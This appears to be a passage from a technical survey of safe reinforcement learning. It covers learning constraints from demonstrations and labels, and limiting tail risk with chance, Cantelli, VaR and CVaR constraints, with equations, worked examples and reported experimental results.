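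The inequality also has to hold for the episodes of the finished policy. Training makes this less likely, because an agent that searches for reward tends to end up where the learned cost is too low, since it can get reward there with the least learned cost. Li and colleagues trained one cost model only on recordings collected in advance, and the resulting policy had a mean true cost of 22.70 in the Goal task, above the limit of 20. When they also labelled some episodes from the policy during training and updated the model, the mean true cost fell to 18.50.

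### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Safe demonstrations rarely provide such an inequality. Suppose an expert crosses a five-by-five board from the left end of the middle row to the right end. The direct route takes four moves and passes through three cells between the start and the goal. The expert instead moves up a row, goes along it and comes back down, in six moves. This route covers seven cells, including the start and the goal, so those seven are safe. Each of the other 18 may be safe or forbidden, which leaves 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible constraints. If the expert takes the shortest permitted route, at least one of the three cells on the direct route must be forbidden. That rules out only one in eight of the possible constraints, leaving 229,376.

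ICRL methods look for a small constraint, which here would be a single cell, but any of the three would explain the detour. If the hazard is in the middle cell and the learner forbids the one to its left, an agent that later has to cross the board from top to bottom may drive through the hazard. The recording contains no evidence of a hazard in the bottom row, because the expert had no reason to go there, so the least restrictive constraint treats a hazardous cell in that row as safe. Forbidding all 18 cells would avoid both mistakes but make most new tasks impossible.

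Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe how a learner can infer an extremely restrictive constraint. Many training algorithms encourage a policy to act somewhat randomly, so it occasionally visits every reachable state. A constraint learner that looks for differences between this policy and the expert therefore tends to forbid every state the expert did not visit. Demonstrations of several tasks under the same constraint reduce the problem because together they cover more of the environment.

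For finite problems, Kim and colleagues give a condition under which demonstrations determine the constraint. An expert's visit frequencies are how often it takes each action in each state, and the cost function is a vector with one number per state-action pair. If the constraint keeps every expert from earning a higher reward, every expert's expected cost equals the limit. The difference between any two experts' visit frequencies is then at right angles to the cost vector, so enough different experts should leave only one possible direction for that vector. The condition requires as many experts as there are state-action pairs, none of them a mixture of the others. With four moves in each of 25 cells, that means 100 experts with 100 different rewards. Even then, more than one direction remains possible, because each expert's visit frequencies add up to one, so adding the same number to every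 cost keeps the cost vector at right angles to all the differences.

Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems. Their algorithm instead looks for a policy that is no more costly than the expert under any constraint in a chosen class. In each round it picks the constraint under which the policies so far look worst compared with the expert, then trains a new policy that may cost no more than the expert does under that constraint. If the true cost c* belongs to the class, some constraint found along the way yields a policy π that earns at least as much as the expert π_E and satisfies

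$$J(\pi,c^*)\ \le\ J(\pi_E,c^*)+\bar\epsilon\,T,$$

where T is the episode length and ε̄ measures how far the search for constraints fell short of the best single choice in hindsight. With enough rounds ε̄ goes to zero. This links the policy to the true cost without identifying it, but J is an expected total, so single episodes may still cost far more than the expert's. The result also covers only the task in the demonstrations.

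### From step scores to whole episodes

In continuous tasks, the network φ(s, a) from the opening section scores each step. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the score with a car changing lanes, where φ is the share of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. Multiplying the step scores gives the feasibility of an episode:

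$$\phi(\tau)=\prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t).$$

As the opening section showed, 1,000 steps with a score of 0.999 each give a product of 0.37. Over 100 steps, the same driving gives a product of 0.90. For a 1,000-step episode to reach 0.95, the typical step would need to score about 0.99995, and few networks can be expected to be that precise.

The product, 0.37, treats the judgements of different steps as independent, but the true probability depends on who objects to which step. If the same person in every thousand objects to all 1,000 steps, 99.9% of people accept the whole episode, whereas if a different person objects to each step, nobody accepts it. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues note that φ(τ) need not be a product and can be any function that gives the probability that someone would judge the episode safe.

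### A lower quantile instead of the mean

Limited data leave φ(τ) itself uncertain. Earlier Bayesian methods, such as the VICRL method in the opening section, learn a distribution over constraints but then use its mean. The mean does not show how much data supports it, and there is no reason why it should be at least as strict as the true constraint. Confidence-aware ICRL, the method that Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues propose, takes a desired confidence λ as an input and uses a lower quantile of the distribution. The quantile φ*(τ) is the highest value for which

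$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)\ \ge\ \lambda.$$

They model the uncertainty about φ(τ) with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown proportion. It has two parameters, and its density at x is proportional to

$$x^{\alpha_1-1}(1-x)^{\alpha_2-1}.$$

One can read α₁ − 1 as the number of observations in favour of "safe" and α₂ − 1 as the number in favour of "unsafe". The two distributions below have the same mean, and the last column gives the quantile for 90% confidence.

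| α₁, α₂ | Corresponding observations | Mean | φ* at λ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 8 safe, 0 unsafe | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 90, 10 | 89 safe, 9 unsafe | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A method that uses the mean would treat two episodes with the same mean alike, even if one had much less evidence. Using the quantile gives the episode with less evidence a lower score, and the constraint relaxes as evidence accumulates.

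The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Train a policy under the current φ*, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. An average over 50 episodes estimates how well the policy meets the constraint.
2. Update the network that produces α₁ and α₂. The network compares the episode in question with each demonstration, and every comparison adds a fraction of an observation to each side. Training adjusts the weights so that the demonstrations become more probable under the quantile constraint.
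3. Recompute φ* from the new parameters.

The method also lets users check whether they have enough demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the constraint at a given confidence level is so strict that the policy earns little reward. If the reward is lower than users need, they can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues compared the method with four others on five simulated robots and two motorway tasks based on recordings of human drivers, and repeated each experiment 50 times. At a confidence of 70%, the share of episodes that violated the true constraint fell below 30% for every robot except the Biased Pendulum, where all the methods had trouble. On the Blocked Walker, they tried confidences of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% with 150 demonstrations each. Higher confidence led to fewer violations and less reward. At a fixed confidence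 of 80%, the reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300.

### Is the confidence calibrated?

Confidence and violation rate measure different things, although Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as consistent with a confidence of 70%. Confidence is how often the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, and the violation rate is the share of episodes that break the true constraint. If the learned constraint is slightly too loose in all 50 runs, and each policy breaks the true constraint in 10% of its episodes, the violation rate is well below 30% even though the learned constraint was strict enough in 0% of runs.

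The α values are also network outputs rather than counts of actual observations, so the quantile is only as reliable as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. To check the network, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues took 250 feasible and 250 infeasible episodes, sorted them into five bins by predicted feasibility, and compared the predictions in each bin with the true labels. The average gap was smaller than VICRL's for four robots and similar for the Biased Pendulum.

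This tests whether the predicted feasibilities fit the labels, not whether the true constraint is on the right side of the 70% quantile in 70% of cases. Testing the latter would require repeating the whole procedure with many sets of demonstrations and counting how often the learned constraint was at least as strict as the true one, which is possible in a simulator. In addition, the statement about φ* applies to only one episode at a time. An agent that chooses among thousands of possible episodes will favour those whose scores are too high, so the confidence for the episodes it chooses may be much lower than λ.

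Even a perfectly calibrated constraint would not solve the problem described in the previous section, because the policy step limits an average. As printed, the algorithm requires the mean of φ* to be at most a small number ε, but a high φ* means that an episode is safe, so the limit makes sense only if it applies to 1 − φ*. With that correction, an ε of 5% allows the policy to produce wholly infeasible episodes 5% of the time. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a policy will respect the true constraint. Relating confidence in the constraint to a finished policy's failure rate also requires test episodes. Zhang and colleagues add that both this method and Xu and Liu's uncertainty-aware ICRL still need trial and error in the environment.

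### Why comparisons can understate severe costs

Learning from people's judgements leads to a different error. In the Bradley-Terry model from the opening section, the probability that a person prefers one episode to another depends on the difference between the episodes' learned costs. If people made mistakes exactly as the model assumes, more often in close cases, the frequency of mistakes would reveal the size of the differences. However, Li and colleagues assume consistent answers, and in their control tasks a program generates the answers from the true cost. The answers then always favour a safe episode over an unsafe one, whether the unsafe one costs slightly more or twenty times as much, so they don't reveal the size of the difference.

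A learned cost may therefore rank episodes correctly but give the wrong mean. Suppose nine out of ten episodes cost 10 and the tenth costs 200. The mean is 29, which exceeds a limit of 25. A learned cost that assigns −1 to each of the nine and +1 to the tenth ranks them all correctly and puts each on the correct side of the learned limit of zero. But the mean learned cost is −0.8, so the agent appears to meet the constraint.

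Li and colleagues argue that real costs often have this lopsided shape, with a long tail of severe episodes, because one accident leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to stay in a dangerous position for a while. Their method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), changes the training loss so that unsafe episodes receive higher costs. With y = 1 for a safe episode and y = 0 for an unsafe one, the loss for the safety labels becomes

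$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\log\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)+(1-y)\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)\Big].$$

The number δ is the width of a "dead zone" above the limit, and δ = 0 gives the ordinary loss. For an unsafe episode with a learned cost of 1, the ordinary loss pushes the cost up with a strength of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. With δ = 1, the strength is σ(0) = 0.5, so the cost rises further in the same number of training steps.

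In three navigation tasks, the agents had the following results, averaged over five seeds. The rows marked "ordinary" use the Bradley-Terry model without the dead zone.

| Task (true limit) | Cost model | Learned cost (limit 0) | True cost | Reward | Accuracy of cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | ordinary | 0.12 | 26.97 | 24.26 | 85% |
| Goal (20) | PbCRL | 0.50 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 87% |
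| Push (35) | ordinary | 1.62 | 41.85 | 4.09 | 84% |
| Push (35) | PbCRL | −0.73 | 34.86 | 3.20 | 86% |
| Button (40) | ordinary | −0.51 | 50.78 | 9.01 | 82% |
| Button (40) | PbCRL | −0.12 | 37.51 | 8.73 | 80% |

PbCRL kept the mean true cost below the limit in all three tasks. In Button, it did so with the less accurate cost model, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a learned constraint is strict enough. PPO with a multiplier, which used the true cost, slightly exceeded the limit in Goal (20.70) and Push (36.17). The ordinary model did stay within the limit in one walking task, with a mean true cost of 4.91 against a limit of 5.

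### A larger tail is not the correct tail

Li and colleagues prove a corollary about the dead zone. For any level z > 0 within the range of the costs, the learned cost reaches z more often with the dead zone than without it:

$$P(\hat C^{DZ}\ge z)\ >\ P(\hat C\ge z).$$

The proof assumes that both versions start from the same learned costs, then compares their updates. An unsafe episode's cost is then always higher in the version with the dead zone, and the inequality is supposed to follow. But the argument covers only unsafe episodes. It also assumes that each episode's cost is updated separately, whereas in a neural network, changing one episode's cost also affects others.

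The corollary does not include the true cost. In the example with ten episodes, suppose the dead zone raises the learned cost of the severe episode from 1 to 2. The tail is larger, as the corollary implies, but the mean is −0.7, so the agent still appears safe. The learned cost would have to exceed 9 for the mean to be positive. The proof does not establish when the cost will pass 9 or that it will not rise too high. In the experiments, a δ of 0.1 was too small, 2 made the agent too cautious, and 1 worked best. Li and colleagues could tell because they had the true costs.

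They also adjust δ during training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe episodes with the labeled share. This corrects some errors, but not the one in the example, where both shares are already 10%. The measured distance between the learned and true cost distributions fell from 42.7 to 16.8 in the Goal task and from 78.8 to 44.3 in the Button task. This suggests that the dead zone brings the learned costs closer to the real ones on these tasks, though a sizeable gap remains.

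### Variation that training needs

PbCRL has a further term in its loss, which rewards the cost model for giving different costs to different episodes:

$$L_{\mathrm{SNR}}=-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C(\tau))}{H}.$$

Var(Ĉ(τ)) is the variance of the learned cost within a batch of episodes, H is the entropy of the preference labels, which is high when the answers are evenly divided, and ζ sets the weight of the term. Li and colleagues call the ratio a signal-to-noise ratio. Variance helps, for example, when an agent chooses between two routes. If both have a learned cost of 0, the agent has no safety reason to prefer either. If the learned costs are −1 and +1, the next update can make the route with the higher cost less likely. The gradient of the policy's expected cost is the covariance between an episode's cost and the gradient of its log-probability, so its size has an upper bound that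 grows with the variance of the cost. A higher bound allows larger updates but does not guarantee that they are useful.

In the Goal task, the agent with a ζ of 0.001 had a mean cost of 18.4 halfway through training, under the limit of 20, while the agent without the ζ term averaged 24.8. By the end, both averaged about 18.5, but the agent with the term got more reward (23.4 against 20.7). A ζ of 0.01 made training unstable and reduced the final reward to 6.5.

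The agent can use this variation between episodes to learn which ones to avoid. PbCRL's mean cost in the Goal task also varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.03 across the five, but the agent can't learn from this variation because each run trains separately.

### Asking only which episodes are unsafe

PbCRL has trouble with severe costs because it limits the mean cost. A chance constraint depends only on whether an episode exceeds the limit, so a learner that classifies episodes correctly does not need to estimate how far over they are. TraCeS, the method Low and Kumar (2025) present in *TRACES*, takes this approach. It needs only a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each recorded stretch of behaviour, and the recordings need not come from an expert.

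They first considered learning a cost for each step together with a budget, but labels cannot separate the two, since adding the same amount to the total cost and to the budget changes nothing. TraCeS estimates the probability that an episode is still safe after each step and takes the ratio of successive estimates:

$$p_t=\frac{\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t)}{\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}.$$

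If the estimates after three steps are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.66, the scores are 0.99, 1 and 0.67, and their product is again 0.66. As in ICRL, the feasibility of the episode is a product of step scores, but here each score also depends on what happened before. The same encounter with a hazard can leave the probability almost unchanged early in an episode and reduce it sharply once the budget is nearly used up. In the experiments, the inferred cost usually peaked just after the true cost passed the budget of 25. These scores suit limits on whole episodes, but limiting the danger of each step would require other information.

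TraCeS requires the mean of the product to be at least 0.9, so that roughly nine episodes in ten are safe. For training, Low and Kumar replace this with a condition on the sum of logarithms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log p_t\Big]\ \ge\ \log 0.9\approx-0.105.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the new condition is at least as strict as the original. If every episode has a feasibility of either 1 or 0.01, the original condition allows about 10% of episodes to have the low value, while the new one allows only 2.3%. Low and Kumar then discount the later terms, which weakens the new condition, so a policy that meets the discounted condition may fail the original one.

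TraCeS kept the mean true cost below 25 in all twelve simulated tasks, each run with eight seeds. The version with a separate cost and budget failed in several tasks, most clearly with the one-legged Hopper, where its mean cost was 284 compared with 17 for TraCeS. TraCeS gave up some reward, for instance scoring 2,211 on Walker2d against 2,682 for an agent given the true cost. Low and Kumar measured reward and mean cost but not the share of safe episodes, so their results don't show whether nine in ten episodes were safe, as the constraint requires. A script provided the labels, so it is also unclear how the method performs when human labelers disagree.

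### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

Another approach deals with an unknown constraint without inferring one. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, CoCoRL, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023. It treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the agent use only mixtures of the demonstrated safe behaviour. It does not require knowledge of the experts' rewards.

Mixtures are safe on average whatever the cost function is. If the agent follows demonstrated policy k in a share w_k of its episodes, its expected cost is

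$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}},c)=\sum_k w_k\,J(\pi_k,c),$$

which cannot exceed d if none of the J(π_k, c) does. The same reasoning works for a chance constraint, because violation probabilities average in the same way, and for an almost-sure constraint, because every episode follows one of the safe policies from start to finish. It fails for CVaR. Let one policy always cost 10, and let another cost 100 in 1% of its episodes and nothing otherwise. For each of them, the worst 10% of episodes average 10. In an equal mixture, the worst 10% consist of the 0.5% that cost 100 and 9.5% that cost 10, and they average 14.5.

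The stricter guarantees also depend on the agent mixing policies by choosing one at the start of each episode. A single policy with the same average visit frequencies as the mixture would have the same expected cost, but it could combine the costly parts of two demonstrations in one episode, so those guarantees would no longer follow.

Kim and colleagues argue that this approach may perform very badly on a new task, because the agent can only replay what experts did. For example, a kitchen robot with demonstrations only of making toast and washing dishes cannot combine them to lay the table. SafeQIL is less restrictive because it bounds the estimated value of unfamiliar states without ruling them out.

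### Learning what is forbidden from safe data

CF-KKT, the method by Zhang and colleagues from the opening section, also starts from safe demonstrations alone, but it treats an alternative as forbidden only if it would have earned more reward than the expert's behaviour. To find such alternatives, it adds random noise to the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and predicts the result with its model of the robot's dynamics. It then compares the reward with that of the expert's actions, including an estimate of the reward earned after the stretch ends.

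Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is correct if the expert is globally optimal and both the dynamics model and the estimate of future reward are exact. Under these conditions, any alternative that earns more reward than the expert must break the constraint in at least one step. They do not expect the conditions to hold exactly in practice. The result also doesn't identify which step broke the constraint. The training loss raises the average constraint value over the whole stretch, so it can also mark harmless steps next to a forbidden one, although Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of the states in the selected stretches were forbidden.

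In four simulated mazes, the unsafe region learned by CF-KKT had an average overlap of 0.71 with the real one, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. Overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the area that either covers, so 1 would be a perfect match. For every method, the 15% of positions with the highest scores counted as unsafe, so the overlap measures how well each method found the shape of the region but not whether it set the limit at the right level.

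A route planner then used the learned constraints. In the maze with a round obstacle, it broke the real constraint in 8.0% of steps with CF-KKT's constraint and 14.0% with ICSDICE's. It had no violations with the true constraint, so the learned constraints account for all of them. In the zigzag maze, the planner cut the maze's corners and broke the constraint in 6.0% of steps even with the true constraint, compared with 9.3% with CF-KKT's.

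On the more complex simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 35% and 97% relative to ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. The average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step episode fell from 82.3 to 15.3 for the BlockedAnt robot and from 87.5 to 2.8 for another four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues define the true constraint as one that must hold at every step with probability one, so even an average of 2.8 violating steps per episode does not satisfy it.

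## Limiting the high-cost tail of the distribution

Whether a policy satisfies a chance constraint or a CVaR constraint depends on how its cost varies between episodes. The training methods described so far estimate only the mean, so algorithms for stricter limits have to estimate something more about the cost distribution, and they differ mainly in what they estimate.

### Why an ordinary cost critic is not enough

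Most safe reinforcement-learning algorithms train a cost critic, a network that estimates the expected future cost from each state. It learns from the Bellman equation

$$V^C(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[c+\gamma V^C(s')\big],$$

where c is the cost of the next step and s′ is the state that follows. The equation works because averages add up: the expected cost of two steps is the sum of their expected costs. The critic therefore gives the same value to an action that always costs 10 and to one that costs 0 or 20 with equal probability.

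The quantile of a total cost is not generally the sum of the quantiles for each step. On the frozen lake from the section on average limits, a single ice tile has a 10% chance of a slip, so the 95th percentile of its cost is 10.5. Six times 10.5 is 63, but the 95th percentile for the six-tile route is 23. Variances add up only if the costs of different steps are uncorrelated, but a robot stuck in a hazard incurs a cost at every step, so its costs are correlated.

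One solution is to track the cost accumulated so far, y, as part of the state. When a step adds a cost c, the square of the running total grows by

$$(y+c)^2-y^2=c^2+2yc.$$

When an episode has accumulated cost y, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc to the square of the episode's total cost, C. For example, costs of 3 and then 5 add 9 and 55, which makes 64, the square of 8. An algorithm can treat c² + 2yc as another step cost and train an ordinary critic on it. This yields the mean of C², and subtracting the square of the mean cost gives the variance. The critic needs y as an input because the same step adds more to the square when the accumulated cost is higher.

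The other solution is a distributional critic, which learns the whole distribution of future cost. If Z(s, a) is the random future cost after action a in state s, then

$$Z(s,a)\ \overset{D}{=}\ c+\gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where the D means that both sides have the same distribution. A common version of this critic outputs a fixed number of quantiles and learns them by quantile regression. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 per unit if the observed cost lies above the estimate and 0.05 per unit if it lies below. The estimate therefore settles where 5% of the outcomes are higher. Averaging the highest quantiles gives an estimate of the CVaR. With 32 quantiles, the number that Tetteh and Fleming used in one experiment, the worst 10% corresponds to about the top three or four.

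### A bound from the mean and the variance

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality, bounds the violation probability for any distribution with a known mean μ and variance σ². Let the limit d lie above the mean by g = d − μ. For any u ≥ 0,

$$P(C\ge d)=P(C-\mu+u\ge g+u)\ \le\ P\big((C-\mu+u)^2\ge (g+u)^2\big)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(g+u)^2}.$$

The first inequality holds because any number that is at least g + u also has a square of at least (g + u)². The second is Markov's inequality, applied to a square whose mean is σ² + u². The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/g, which gives

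$$P(C\ge d)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

To guarantee a violation probability of at most ε, it is enough to keep this fraction at or below ε, or equivalently

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\ \le\ d.$$

Here σ describes the spread in cost between episodes of one policy. Some papers add one standard deviation across training seeds to the mean cost, but that standard deviation measures how much the policies trained from different seeds differ from one another.

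For a limit of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and an ε of 5%, the square root is √19 ≈ 4.36, so the mean must be at most 100 − 4.36 × 20 = 12.8. If the cost has a Gaussian distribution, 1.645 standard deviations are enough and the mean can be as high as 67.1.

| Allowed violations | Highest mean, any distribution | Highest mean, Gaussian cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.0 | 74.4 |
| 5% | 12.8 | 67.1 |
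| 1% | none | 53.5 |

For an ε of 1%, the mean cost would have to be −99, which is impossible if costs cannot be negative. The policy would first have to reduce the standard deviation of its cost to about 10.

The mean and standard deviation alone do not justify allowing a mean cost above 12.8, even though 12.8 looks overcautious. If a policy's episodes cost 8.2 in 95% of cases and 100 in the other 5%, the mean is 12.8, the standard deviation is 20, and exactly 5% of episodes reach the limit. If the cost were Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, fewer than one episode in 100,000 would reach it.

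The Cantelli condition also limits the CVaR. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes is at most μ + σ√(1/ε − 1), the same expression as above. Any policy that meets this condition therefore satisfies both the chance constraint and the CVaR constraint for the same d and ε.

On the frozen lake, the cost of slipping on one ice tile has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9, so the cost of the six-tile route has a variance of 54 and a mean of 9. For a limit of 15, the upper bound on the violation probability is 54/(54 + 36) = 60%, while the actual probability is 11.4%. Rejecting the ice route is correct when ε is 5%. When ε is 12%, the route satisfies the real constraint but still fails the test based on the bound. If ε stays at 5%, the designer has to raise the limit to 41 for the route to pass that test, although the 95th percentile of the route's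 cost is only 23.

### VaR-CPO

Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization (VaR-CPO), which Tangri and Calliess described in a preprint of February 2026, uses this bound as the constraint in CPO. In squared form the constraint is

$$\beta\sigma^2-(d-\mu)^2\le 0,\qquad \beta=\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1.$$

To train on it, the algorithm needs a cost for each step. Expanding the squares and inserting the formula for the growth of C² gives, without discounting,

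$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\mu^2}{\varepsilon}+d^2,\qquad \tilde c_t=\beta c_t^2+2(\beta y_t+d)\,c_t.$$

For d = 15 and ε = 5%, a snow tile that costs 2 has a modified cost of 136 at the start of an episode and 896 once the agent has accumulated a cost of 10. The all-snow route totals 3,096, which is within its limit of 3,105. The all-ice route has a lower total, 2,835, but fails because its limit is only 1,845. Its limit is lower because the limit depends on the policy's own mean cost, which is lower on ice.

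Each round of training has four steps.

1. Run episodes with the current policy, with the accumulated cost and the current discount added to the state.
2. Estimate the mean cost and the mean modified cost from these episodes.
3. If the mean cost is below d, use the Cantelli constraint. Otherwise, switch to recovery mode.
4. Look for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets a linear approximation of the constraint and stays close to the current policy. A cap δ on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose their actions, defines "close". The algorithm then updates its critics.

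Recovery mode is necessary because (d − μ)² is also large when the mean is far above the limit. With d = 100, σ = 20 and a mean of 190, the squared gap is 8,100 and βσ² is 7,600, so a policy whose mean cost is almost twice the limit would satisfy the formula. In recovery mode the algorithm instead requires μ ≤ d, as ordinary CPO does, and does not limit the tail until the mean falls below d.

Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot the constraint:

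$$\beta\sigma^2-(d-\mu)^2\ \le\ K\Big(A_{\tilde c}+\frac{2A_c}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mu_k+\frac{A_c}{1-\gamma}\Big)\Big),\qquad K=\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The left-hand side refers to the new policy, and μ_k is the old policy's mean cost. A_c and A_c̃ are the largest changes, over all states, that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected cost and the expected modified cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, K is 1,400. If A_c = 1, μ_k = 10 and ε = 5%, the second term alone allows an overshoot of about six million, compared with a d² of 10,000 for a limit of 100. The theorem therefore bounds the overshoot, but with these values the bound is too high to certify a policy.

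Both the theorem and Cantelli's inequality use the true mean and variance, but the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of episodes. Suppose 2% of episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost 5, with a limit of 100 and an ε of 1%. In this case, 36% of 50-episode batches contain no high-cost episodes. For those batches, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the policy appears to satisfy the constraint by a wide margin.

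Tangri and Calliess tested VaR-CPO in two environments with five seeds each. In IcyLake, the 4 × 4 grid with snow and ice, the aim was to keep the 95th percentile of cost below 15. They compared VaR-CPO with unconstrained PPO, ordinary CPO and CPPO, a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on CVaR. All four agents learned to reach the goal. PPO and CPO took the shortest path across the ice, CPPO met the constraint on average but still had some violations, and only VaR-CPO switched completely to snow. The constraint allows violations in 5% of episodes, so occasional violations alone don't count as failure.

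In EcoAnt, a simulated four-legged robot has to run forwards on a limited battery while random noise disturbs its movements. The episode ends if the battery runs out, and the constraint allows this in at most 10% of episodes. With a battery of 500 units, enough for untrained agents to start out safe, VaR-CPO never exhausted the battery during training, while CPO and CPPO sometimes did. With a battery of 50, the agents started out unsafe, so this run tested whether they could recover. VaR-CPO was the only constrained method that brought battery use under control and still ran competitively.

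Tangri and Calliess attribute the zero failures to VaR-CPO's ability to estimate the mean and variance of energy use from safe episodes, whereas a method that measures failures needs some failures to learn from. The conservative bound probably contributed too, since at an ε of 10% it requires the mean to stay three standard deviations below the limit. The comparison with CPO also doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the cost signal, because CPO received a cost of 1 when the battery ran out and 0 otherwise, while VaR-CPO received the energy used at every step.

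### Averaging the worst episodes

Methods that limit CVaR are older. Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone developed algorithms for both CVaR and chance constraints in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. For CVaR they start from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

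For the ice route with ε = 5%, ν = 13 gives 39.3, ν = 23 gives 26.4, and ν = 33 gives 33.3. The minimum value, 26.4, is the CVaR, and it occurs at ν = 23, which is the VaR.

For a fixed ν, the expression in braces is an ordinary average, so an algorithm can use a Lagrange multiplier as before. The excess over ν depends on the whole episode, so Chow and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state. Training adjusts ν, the policy and the multiplier together. Chow and colleagues prove that this process converges to a locally optimal policy, which no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better. Tangri and Calliess add that the method gives no guarantee about violations during training.

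The approach also uses data inefficiently. If ν is at the 95th percentile, only about five episodes in a batch of 100 exceed it, and the other 95 contribute nothing to the average excess.

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the tail with a critic. As *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, describes it, WCSAC learns the mean Q^C and the variance V^C of future cost for each state and action and assumes a Gaussian distribution. The CVaR then has a closed form,

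$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(s,a)=Q^C(s,a)+k_\varepsilon\sqrt{V^C(s,a)},$$

where k_ε is the height of the standard normal density at its ε-quantile, divided by ε. It is 2.06 for 5% and 1.75 for 10%. For the ice route this gives 24.2, a little below the true CVaR of 26.4. The error is much larger for the robot that has no cost in 90% of its episodes and a cost of 250 in the other 10%. Its standard deviation is 75, so the formula gives 157 for the worst 10%, but the true average is 250. A 2023 version of WCSAC uses a quantile critic, which does not need the Gaussian assumption.

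Even with a perfect quantile critic, an algorithm can underestimate the tail cost if it averages the critic's CVaR estimates over states. Suppose the same robot always incurs a cost of 0 on a clear floor and 250 on a crowded one. Because the layout determines the cost, the CVaR is also 0 for a clear floor and 250 for a crowded one. The average over layouts is 25, which meets a limit of 25 even though the worst 10% of episodes cost 250. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) gives this underestimate as the likely reason the quantile version of WCSAC exceeded its cost limits in Safety-Gymnasium, where it also earned the highest rewards.

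WCSAC also adjusts its multiplier according to the critic's estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that the penalty stays too small if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Its method instead adjusts the multiplier using the CVaR of costs observed in recent episodes. The method's Safety-Gymnasium tables report only mean cost, according to Tetteh and Fleming, so they don't show how well it controls the tail.

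Tetteh and Fleming tried both ideas. These were among the four families of constraints that, as the section on average limits described, failed overall on the navigation tasks. One family set the multiplier from the costs of the last ten training episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so the signal is noisy. Another family used a quantile critic, so that the penalty could vary with the state and action. A third gave the agent its remaining budget as part of the state, and a fourth maximised reward only in states from which the agent was predicted to stay safe. Tetteh and Fleming tested the two tail-based families again on the button-pressing task. The reward stayed near zero, and the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 200 and 420, against a limit of 25.

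In the running tasks, by contrast, simpler methods were enough. Tetteh and Fleming built a controller with a quantile critic, a CVaR penalty and an exploration rule that steers the agent towards actions whose reward might be high and whose cost might be low. It brought the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes under 25 in the two tasks where the standard methods had the highest-cost tails. Versions without the CVaR penalty or without the exploration rule also achieved this, as did ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a lower limit on the mean. An algorithm may not need a tail estimate when safe and well-rewarded episodes are common.

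### Weighting the quantiles

Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. They take a weighted average of all quantiles,

$$R_w(C)=\int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,w(u)\,du,$$

in which the weights w(u) are non-negative, never decrease as u rises and integrate to one. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 1/ε on the worst share ε and zero elsewhere gives the CVaR. A designer who cares about both can put half the weight on each, which for the ice route and an ε of 5% gives (9 + 26.4)/2 = 17.7.

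*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* proposes the SRCPO algorithm for such constraints. SRCPO approximates the weights by a step function, which turns the measure into a combination of several CVaRs, each with its own ν. An inner loop trains policies for given values of ν, and an outer loop learns which values lead to the highest reward among policies that meet the constraints. The outer problem may have several local optima, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the values and gradually shifts it towards the better ones.

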